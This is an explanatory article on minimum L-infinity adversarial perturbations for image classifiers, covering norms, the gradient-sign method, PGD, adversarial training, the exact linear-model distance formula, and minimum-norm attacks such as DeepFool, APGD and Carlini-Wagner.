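# Minimum L-infinity adversarial perturbations: measuring an image classifier's robustness and reading which features it uses

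## Background: image classifiers, pixel changes and adversarial examples

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an input that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. With image classifiers, the change can be too small for a person to see. Researchers measure the smallest change that causes a misclassification and use its size as a score of the classifier's robustness. They usually measure size by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. They also magnify the perturbation and display it as an image, which they treat as evidence of which features the classifier uses.

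### Images, scores and boundaries

An image classifier receives a colour picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and we can treat it as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Ordinary image files store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers divide these values by 255, so that 0 means no light and 1 means full brightness. The smallest step a file can record is then 1/255, or about 0.004. Researchers often measure changes in these steps, so a change of 8/255 is eight steps.

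Research on adversarial examples mostly uses two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) and fall into ten classes, such as airplane, cat, frog and truck. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them dog breeds, and most ImageNet models take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels.

A neural network turns the list of pixel values into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A function named softmax converts the scores $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

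$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, to lower a loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the number assigned to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is 0.41, and it falls towards zero as the number for cat rises from 0.67 towards 1.

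*The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, an essay for newcomers, describes a classifier as dividing the space of images into regions, one for each class, though a region may be in many separate pieces. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that moves an image across that boundary, and the minimum perturbation is the size of the smallest such change. The boundary looks flat at a small enough scale. At the scale of real pictures it may be very wrinkled, and according to the essay, changing one colour value by a single step could move an image across it.

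The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels makes it practical to search for a small change that crosses the decision boundary, which would be hopeless to find by blind search in so many dimensions. The gradient consists of 150,528 slopes, one per pixel value, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure already used to train networks, computes them all in one pass. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an attack is the same calculation as training, except that an attack holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, while training holds the image fixed and changes the weights to lower it.

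### Three ways to measure a change

Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to the pixel values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures in common use. The L0 size counts the pixels that change at all (in a colour picture, a pixel counts if any of its three values moves). The other two are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

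If four greyscale pixels, with one value each, change by +2/255, −1/255, 0 and +2/255, the L0 size of the change is 3 because three pixels changed. The L2 size is √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4)/255 = 3/255, or about 0.012. The L-infinity size is 2/255, or about 0.008, and it would stay the same if the second and third pixels also changed by 2/255.

On a full picture, L2 and L-infinity can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Shifting all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 has an L-infinity size of 0.016 and an L2 size of about 6.1, and few people will notice it. Turning a single black pixel white has a smaller L2 size, about 1.7, but an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. Carlini and Wagner held that no such measure perfectly captures human judgements of similarity, and declined to say which was best.

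### From the discovery to the gradient-sign method

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They were already looking for the smallest perturbation. For an image $x$ with $m$ values and a wrong class $l$ of their choosing, they posed the problem

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m,$$

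where $f$ is the classifier and the last condition keeps the result a legal picture. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network in general, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for class $l$, and searched over the weighting. For every network they studied and every image they tried, the search found a near-identical picture that the network got wrong. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled a whole column of altered photographs "ostrich".

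Random noise is far less effective than an adversarial perturbation at causing errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network misclassified every training image after adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel. With Gaussian noise about five times as large, it misclassified only 5% of them. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one network often caused errors in another with a different architecture or different training images, though at lower rates.

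Their measure was L2. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used L-infinity instead in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They reasoned that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value moves by less than that. This limit applies to each value separately, which is the kind of limit the L-infinity size expresses.

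The limit also made the attack cheap. Suppose that near the image the loss behaves like a straight-line function of the pixels, with slopes $g_i$. A change $\delta$ then raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no single change may exceed $\varepsilon$, the best choice is to move each value by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the slope is positive and downwards where it is negative, however gentle the slope. In symbols, for a loss $J$, weights $\theta$ and correct label $y$:

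$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient and one step. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, it raised one MNIST network's error rate to 89.4%, and average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. The paper's ImageNet illustration uses $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, which is easy to misread because it is measured on the internal scale of GoogLeNet, the network under attack. It equals one 8-bit step, or 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1.

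Goodfellow and colleagues also argued from the method's success that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, in which thousands of imperceptible changes add up to one large change in the output. This theory has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its gradient-sign counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one.

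Instead of one large step, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, took many steps of 1/255, recomputing the gradient each time and clipping the result so that no value differed from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the one-step method halved the accuracy of the Inception v3 network even at the smallest $\varepsilon$ they tried, 2/255. The repeated steps caused misclassifications more often and damaged the picture less.

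### Adversarial training

If gradients can find the errors, training can include them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an even mix of ordinary images and gradient-sign versions of them, and its error rate on gradient-sign examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

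$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is over the permitted perturbations of each image $x$ with label $y$. Finding the one that raises the loss most is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is over the weights, which are chosen to keep the average of these maximum losses low. In practice, the training program searches for each perturbation with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image and takes a few gradient-sign steps, returning to the permitted range after each. The program then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones.

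On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network using an attack with seven steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. The network's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classified correctly, was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. When a 20-step attack perturbed the images, the adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly. This figure estimates robust accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly under every permitted perturbation. The estimate is an upper bound, since a stronger attack might find errors that this one missed.

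Adversarial training has the same gap, because its formula covers all perturbations within the limit but PGD finds only some of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist. The attack used in training still has to be strong, because networks trained on large one-step perturbations learned to handle those but had no resistance to PGD.

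Robustness also requires a bigger network. The images within L-infinity distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image form a cube around it, and a boundary that separates these cubes has to curve more than one that separates only their centres. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class.

### The customary budgets

A fixed limit on the size of a perturbation is called a budget. Researchers have settled on 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which the review *Auto-ART* (2026) traces to Mądry and colleagues, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes as the most common setup. These are 3.1% and 1.6% of the brightness range. The public leaderboard RobustBench has used both as its fixed budgets since 2020. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) justifies such limits by requiring that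 every permitted image keep its true label. That argument is needed because the file-format argument would cover only changes of up to 1/255, and both budgets are several times larger.

The numbers have not changed since. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses four ImageNet models trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. The best of them scored 79.7% accuracy on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust RobustBench entries at 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and at 78.80% and 62.12% on ImageNet.

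*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a perturbation limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong for CIFAR-10, since even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. That objection matters more to someone defending a real system than to someone who wants to know where a model's boundary lies. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used a small study with human viewers to estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label. People therefore score about 90% on such images, so a model with 75% robust accuracy is about 15 points below the practical ceiling, rather than 25.

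### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, as in the ostrich example. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only change the answer from one breed of sled dog to another, so Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class that the model rated least likely, which can change the answer from a dog to an airplane. Targeted attacks are harder, but running a perfect one towards every wrong class and keeping the smallest perturbation would give the best untargeted attack. An image's minimum perturbation is therefore untargeted, since it may lead to any wrong answer.

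Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they assume. A white-box attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either learn from the model's outputs or build perturbations on a substitute network and hope that they transfer. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy against a seven-step white-box attack. It kept 64.2% when the same attack used an independently trained copy of the network, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when the attack used a copy trained only on unperturbed images. RobustBench and most work on minimum perturbations assume full white-box access, because an attacker without gradients may lack the information to find an error even when a very small perturbation would cause one.

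## The minimum perturbation, defined and worked out for a linear model

### The definition

Take a classifier that gives an image $x$ of $d$ pixel values a score $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The minimum perturbation of $x$ is

$$r(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+\delta) \ge f_y(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

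Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, state the problem in this form for several norms. The first condition requires at least one wrong class to score at least as high as the correct one. The second keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. Pixel values are continuous, so $r(x)$ may not be a whole number of 8-bit steps.

The first condition allows a tie because otherwise there would be no smallest perturbation, only perturbations whose sizes get ever closer to $r(x)$ from above. To cause an outright error, a program has to go slightly past the tie. For example, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02.

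If the model already misclassifies the unmodified image, $\delta = 0$ meets both conditions and the minimum perturbation is 0, as Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) express robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ as the share of images whose minimum perturbation is larger than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0$ this share equals the clean accuracy, because misclassified images have a minimum perturbation of 0 and so are not counted.

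*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses a different convention. It measures the smallest change that alters the model's own answer, right or wrong, so a misclassified image gets a positive distance. The two definitions agree on every image that the model classifies correctly.

### A linear model with two classes

For a linear model the problem has an exact solution that fits on one line. Such a model computes a single score

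$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

and answers with one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The distance of the score from zero, $|f(x)|$, is the margin. Leave the pixel limits aside for now, and suppose that $f(x)$ is positive and the answer is correct. A perturbation changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$, and it has to lower the score by $f(x)$ to reach the boundary. If no entry of $\delta$ is larger than $t$ in absolute value, then

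$$\Big|\sum_i w_i \delta_i\Big| \;\le\; \sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i| \;\le\; t \sum_i |w_i| = t\,\|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights. So $t$ must be at least $f(x)/\|w\|_1$. Setting $\delta_i = -t\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$ turns both inequalities into equalities, and the bound is therefore the answer:

$$r(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_1}.$$

Every pixel with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount, against the sign of its weight if the score has to fall and with the sign if it has to rise. The fast gradient sign method produces the same pattern, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that it is exact for logistic regression, a linear model of this kind. Their logistic regression model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25. Because the method is exact here, 99% of those images had a minimum perturbation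 of 0.25 or less, ignoring limits on pixel values.

The L1 norm appears because it is the dual of the L-infinity norm. The dual of a norm, evaluated at $w$, is the largest value that $w \cdot \delta$ can take when $\delta$ has norm at most 1. The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so L2 is its own dual. In any Lp norm, the shortest distance to a linear boundary is the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives this formula for every $p \ge 1$. The proof uses Hölder's inequality, which is the general form of the chain of inequalities above.

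Suppose a linear model has three pixels with weights $w = (0.5, -0.25, 0.25)$ and a margin of 0.1. The absolute weights sum to 1, so the minimum L-infinity size is 0.1/1 = 0.1, and the perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). It lowers the score by 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.025 = 0.1, which equals the margin. For L2, the margin is divided by √(0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625), or about 0.612, which gives a minimum of about 0.163. The L2 perturbation is about (−0.133, +0.067, −0.067). Its entries are proportional to the weights, so the first pixel moves twice as far as the others. This perturbation has an L-infinity size of about 0.133, above the minimum of 0.1, while the L-infinity perturbation has an L2 size of about 0.173, above the minimum of 0.163.

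With more than two classes, each rival class $j$ has its own flat boundary with the correct class, and the nearest one decides. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, give the general formula, which for L-infinity is

$$r(x) = \min_{j \neq y} \frac{f_y(x) - f_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_1}.$$

The nearest class need not be the one with the second-highest score. If cat leads dog by 0.1 and the absolute differences between their weights sum to 1, the distance to dog is 0.1. If cat leads frog by 0.2 and the absolute differences between the cat and frog weights sum to 4, the distance to frog is 0.05.

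### Why many small changes suffice

If the two-class model has 150,528 inputs, the size of a standard ImageNet picture, with a mean absolute weight of 0.001 and a margin of 1, its absolute weights sum to about 150.5. The minimum perturbation is then 1/150.5, or about 1.7/255. Moving a single input from 0 to 1 changes the score by only 0.001 on average, but the perturbation gives every input's contribution the same sign, so together they add up to the whole margin. Goodfellow and colleagues express this linear argument as a formula. With $n$ inputs and mean absolute weight $m$, such a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed.

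This argument has a gap because the example holds the margin at 1. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the score grows in proportion to $n$, just as the perturbation's effect does, so the ratio between them does not change. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large images have about 50 times as many pixels.

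They also built a linear problem with 10,000 pixels and no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. For an image to reach the decision boundary, every pixel on the right has to move by about 0.5. That half is then mid-grey, and a person could not name the class either.

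As the pixels range over all legal values, the score of a linear model ranges over an interval of length $\|w\|_1$, so the minimum perturbation without pixel limits is the margin as a fraction of that length. The fraction is one half in the black-and-white problem and 0.7% in the 150,528-input example. It is that small when the contributions of pixels with positive and negative weights mostly cancel in an ordinary picture. Having many inputs makes a small perturbation sufficient only when the perturbation can undo such cancellation.

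### What pixel limits change

Pixel values cannot fall below 0, which can make the minimum perturbation larger. Suppose that the first pixel of the three-pixel example has the value 0.04 and the other two are mid-grey. The solution above lowers the first pixel by 0.1, but now it can fall by only 0.04, which lowers the score by 0.02. The other two pixels must lower the score by the remaining 0.08. Each has a weight of magnitude 0.25, so both must move by 0.16. The minimum perturbation therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.16, and the solution is (−0.04, +0.16, −0.16). Clipping the old solution to the legal range would give (−0.04, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the score by only 0.07 and does not change the classifier's answer.

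Hein and Andriushchenko proved that this pattern holds in general. Every pixel with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount $t$, or stops at 0 or 1 if it gets there first. The reduction in the score grows with $t$, and sorting the pixels by how far they can move gives the exact $t$ at which the reduction equals the margin. The limits on pixel values can only raise the minimum, and they may leave no solution. If the three pixels are already at 0, 1 and 0 and the score is still positive, every valid image has a positive score and no perturbation can change the predicted class.

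### Why a deep network has no such formula

The derivation relied on the weights being the same for every image. In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, and it changes from image to image. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 otherwise. Once we fix which units are on or off, the network is linear, so the space of images divides into regions, each with its own linear formula. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) explains that the minimum perturbation within one region is easy to compute. The smallest of these minimums over all regions would be the exact answer, but there are far too many regions to check. A network with only 100 ReLUs has up to $2^{100}$ on-off patterns.

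The minimum perturbation can be computed exactly for small networks. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes one method, which gives each ReLU a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. A solver then finds the smallest perturbation towards each rival class, and the smallest of those is $r(x)$. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that even the simpler problem of deciding whether any perturbation within a given size changes the predicted class often cannot be solved in practice for difficult cases.

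For a nonlinear network, putting the gradient at the image into the linear formula gives an estimate of the distance to the boundary, but with no guarantee of accuracy. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, tested this estimate in L2 on a 12-layer network that told ships from planes using 200 numbers extracted from each CIFAR-10 picture. They compared it with the distance to the closest boundary point that several optimisation programs could find. The estimate was about half that distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and too small by a factor of up to 20 or more for images further away. Following the gradient's direction until the network's answer changed was more accurate, giving a distance that averaged 1.06 times the shortest one, though for 7% of the images the path left the range of legal pictures first. The network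 was small and had few inputs, so these factors may not carry over to larger ones.

Hein and Andriushchenko obtained a guarantee by using the steepest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the image instead of the gradient at the image itself. Dividing the margin by the size of that steepest gradient gives a size below which no perturbation can succeed, provided it stays within the neighbourhood. An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum, since any successful perturbation it finds is at least as large as the minimum, as Scionis and colleagues note. Search algorithms differ in how close they come to the minimum.

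### One size, many perturbations

Several perturbations can have the same minimum size $r(x)$. This happens even in a linear model if some weights are zero, because the pixels with those weights can change by any amount up to $r(x)$ without affecting the score or the perturbation's size. Hein and Andriushchenko choose to set these changes to 0.

In a nonlinear model, even pixels that matter can have this freedom. Suppose a model classifies a two-pixel image as "dark" when both pixels are below 0.3, and both pixels in our image are 0.1. The minimum perturbation has size 0.2. Raising either pixel by 0.2 changes the classification, however the other pixel changes within the same limit. Pictures of two solutions that each raise only one pixel would therefore highlight different pixels.

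A related difficulty for attacks is that a perturbation may be the smallest among its close neighbours without being the smallest of all, which Pintor and colleagues attribute to the shape of the scoring function. If the second pixel starts at 0.05, raising it alone by 0.25 crosses the boundary, and no slight adjustment gives a smaller perturbation that still crosses it. An algorithm that improves its answer in small steps can therefore stop at 0.25, even though raising the first pixel by 0.2 is a smaller perturbation that also crosses the boundary.

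### Confidence, gradient size and random noise

A model's confidence can change without changing its minimum perturbation. Multiplying the weights and the constant of the three-pixel model by 50 raises the margin from 0.1 to 5. If softmax turns the score into probabilities, confidence in the answer rises from 52% to 99.3%. But the sum of the absolute weights also rises from 1 to 50, so the minimum perturbation is still 0.1. Croce and Hein point out that multiplying all of any classifier's scores by the same positive number leaves its decisions, and therefore its adversarial examples, unchanged.

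The gradient's size is not a substitute either. In this example it grew fifty-fold while the boundary stayed in place. In a linear model, all images also have the same gradient, even though some are much closer to the boundary than others.

Within a single trained network, confidence and the minimum perturbation can still be correlated. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the minimum L-infinity perturbation for 10,000 test images on a range of adversarially robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and compared it with the gap between the two highest scores. In most models the two rankings agreed well, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, at which about 93% of pairs of images are in the same order. The correlation was much weaker in two CIFAR-10 models, both trained with methods designed to enlarge the distance to the boundary. *RAT* (2025) reports that the distance to the boundary, measured relative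 to the class the model predicts, detected misclassified images better than common confidence scores did on many benchmarks, so it carries information that those scores lack.

Sensitivity to random noise is also different from the minimum perturbation. Suppose that every weight in the 150,528-input example is +0.001 or −0.001, and that each pixel receives independent uniform noise between $-t$ and $t$. The contributions mostly cancel, so the score changes by an amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.22$t$. A perturbation of 1.7/255 per pixel crosses the boundary when every sign is chosen to move the score toward it. Random noise with $t$ = 1, about 150 times as large, would cross the boundary only if it changed the score by about four and a half standard deviations in that direction.

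*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves that for typical weights, noise must exceed the minimum perturbation by a factor of order $\sqrt{d}$, about 388 here. The exception is a model that uses only one pixel, where noise can't cancel out across pixels and so needs to be no larger than the minimum perturbation, up to a constant. Two models with the same minimum perturbation can therefore differ by a factor of hundreds in the noise they tolerate.

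Franceschi and colleagues extended the result to networks whose boundary is nearly flat around the point closest to the image, and their experiments on deep image classifiers matched the predictions. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise concludes that the boundary is close in a few directions and further away in most. This difference between directions depends on training. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured the distance to the boundary in many directions around test images and found that it varied less in an adversarially trained network.

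## How attacks search for the smallest perturbation

No formula gives a deep network's minimum perturbation, so a program has to search for it. One strategy runs an attack limited to a fixed perturbation size, then repeats it at a smaller size if it succeeded or a larger size if it failed. The other strategy, called a minimum-norm attack, minimizes the size directly. Both strategies give only an upper bound on $r(x)$, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is.

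### Repeating a fixed-size attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training, is still the standard fixed-size attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) presents it as the stronger, iterative alternative to the fast gradient sign method. One L-infinity iteration is

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_\varepsilon\left(x^{(k)} + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla J(x^{(k)})\right),$$

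where $J$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_\varepsilon$ moves every pixel value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original and between 0 and 1.

A PGD run only shows whether it found an error within $\varepsilon$. A binary search over $\varepsilon$ turns these yes-or-no results into a perturbation size. Suppose PGD succeeds at 16/255. The program tries 8/255 next, then 4/255 if that succeeds or 12/255 if it fails, and keeps halving the interval. Ten halvings shrink an interval of 16/255 to one sixty-fourth of an 8-bit step. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks, converts fixed-size attacks this way, with ten search steps and 2,000 model queries in total, or about 200 per search step. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) used PGD in a similar search to get upper bounds on the minimum perturbation, and stopped once the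 size changed by less than 0.00001.

This precision doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose the minimum perturbation is 3/255, and PGD succeeds at 8/255 but misses the perturbations that exist at 4/255. The search then continues between 4/255 and 8/255 and never goes back below 4/255. Halving the interval further only gives a more exact estimate of the size at which this attack begins to succeed.

The total number of iterations is the number of sizes times the iterations per run, times the number of random starting points if the program uses several. In Croce and Hein's test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, PGD took 31,900 seconds with 100 starting points at five sizes. Their own minimum-norm attack, FAB, took 12,093 seconds with the same number of starting points, and its results covered every size. They acknowledged that PGD could save time by skipping an image at larger sizes once it had found an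 error on it at a smaller one.

PGD's accuracy also depends on the step size $\eta$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer may achieve little. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the best point found so far. Each update also uses momentum, combining three quarters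 of the new move with a quarter of the previous one.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity perturbations. When all the attacks used the ordinary training loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. But the average gain was small. APGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the version of PGD that most often did best.

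Changing the loss mattered more. When the attacks maximised the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, the same version of PGD left 50.42% of images correctly classified and APGD left 49.46%. The gradient of the ordinary loss shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and a computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it then has no direction to follow.

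Croce and Hein showed that an attack's result can depend on the scale of a network's scores. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of up to 8/255. Under PGD with the ordinary loss, robust accuracy was 90.2%. When they divided all the network's scores by a million, which changes none of its decisions, the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling. A binary search using the first attack would have put the minimum perturbation above 8/255 for about 90% of the images, when almost none had a minimum that large.

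### DeepFool: repeated linear approximation

DeepFool applies the formula for a linear model again and again. At the current image, it computes each rival class's score gap $f'_k$ and the difference $w'_k$ between that class's gradient and the gradient of the original class. It picks the class $l$ with the smallest distance by that formula, $|f'_k| / \|w'_k\|_1$, and moves the image by

$$r_i = \frac{|f'_l|}{\|w'_l\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w'_l).$$

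DeepFool then recomputes the gradients at the new point and repeats the step until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported that this usually takes fewer than three iterations. They described the method as greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

Each DeepFool step is the smallest one from the current point, but the steps may not add up to the smallest perturbation of the original image. Suppose the first step changes two pixels by (+0.03, +0.03) and the second by (+0.01, −0.01). The total is (+0.04, +0.02), which has an L-infinity size of 0.04. The second pixel could have changed by 0.04 as well without increasing that size, but DeepFool never goes back to make the larger change. It also stops at the first misclassified image it reaches.

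Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method on four small networks, dividing each perturbation's L-infinity size by the largest pixel value in the image. On two CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.008 and 0.015, against 0.024 and 0.028 for the gradient-sign method. On two MNIST networks, they averaged 0.10 and 0.04, against 0.26 and 0.11. The comparison favours DeepFool because its figures average a separate size for each image, while the gradient-sign method used one size for all images, the smallest that caused 90% of them to be misclassified. Many of those images would have been misclassified with a smaller perturbation.

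Croce and Hein later found that DeepFool's mean L-infinity perturbation sizes were 18% to 56% larger than FAB's on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 models. On a standard CIFAR-10 model, the mean was 0.008 for DeepFool and 0.006 for FAB. On an adversarially trained one, it was 0.032 for DeepFool and 0.024 for FAB, or about 8/255 and 6/255.

### Carlini and Wagner: a shrinking threshold

Another approach combines the perturbation's size and the model's error into one function and minimises it by gradient descent. For L-infinity, the obvious function is $c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_\infty$, where $f$ is positive until the model outputs the target class $t$, and $c$ sets the weight of $f$. Carlini and Wagner tried this and got very poor results. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the L-infinity term has a gradient only for the first. A descent step reduces that change but may let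 the second grow to 0.51. The next step then penalises only the second, and the algorithm can alternate between the two without making progress.

Their solution penalises every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{minimise } \; c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(|\delta_i| - \tau,\, 0), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; 0\right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$ before softmax. With $\tau$ at 0.45, both pixels in the example contribute to the penalty. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever the algorithm finds a successful perturbation with every change below $\tau$, it multiplies $\tau$ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can't get below the threshold. The weight $c$ starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. To keep pixel values legal, the algorithm writes each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which always lies between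 0 and 1, and adjusts $w_i$ instead.

The attack needs many rounds of optimisation because each reduction lowers the threshold by 10%, so it takes 33 reductions to go from 1 to below 8/255. The last threshold that worked may also be about 10% above the next one tried. Carlini and Wagner report that their attack is about ten times slower than repeated gradient-sign steps. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) used a version that tried a grid of fixed values instead. On CIFAR-10, the grid had 7 values of $c$ and 25 of $\tau$, with up to 2,000 iterations for each pair, or up to 350,000 per image. The experiment covered only 100 test images.

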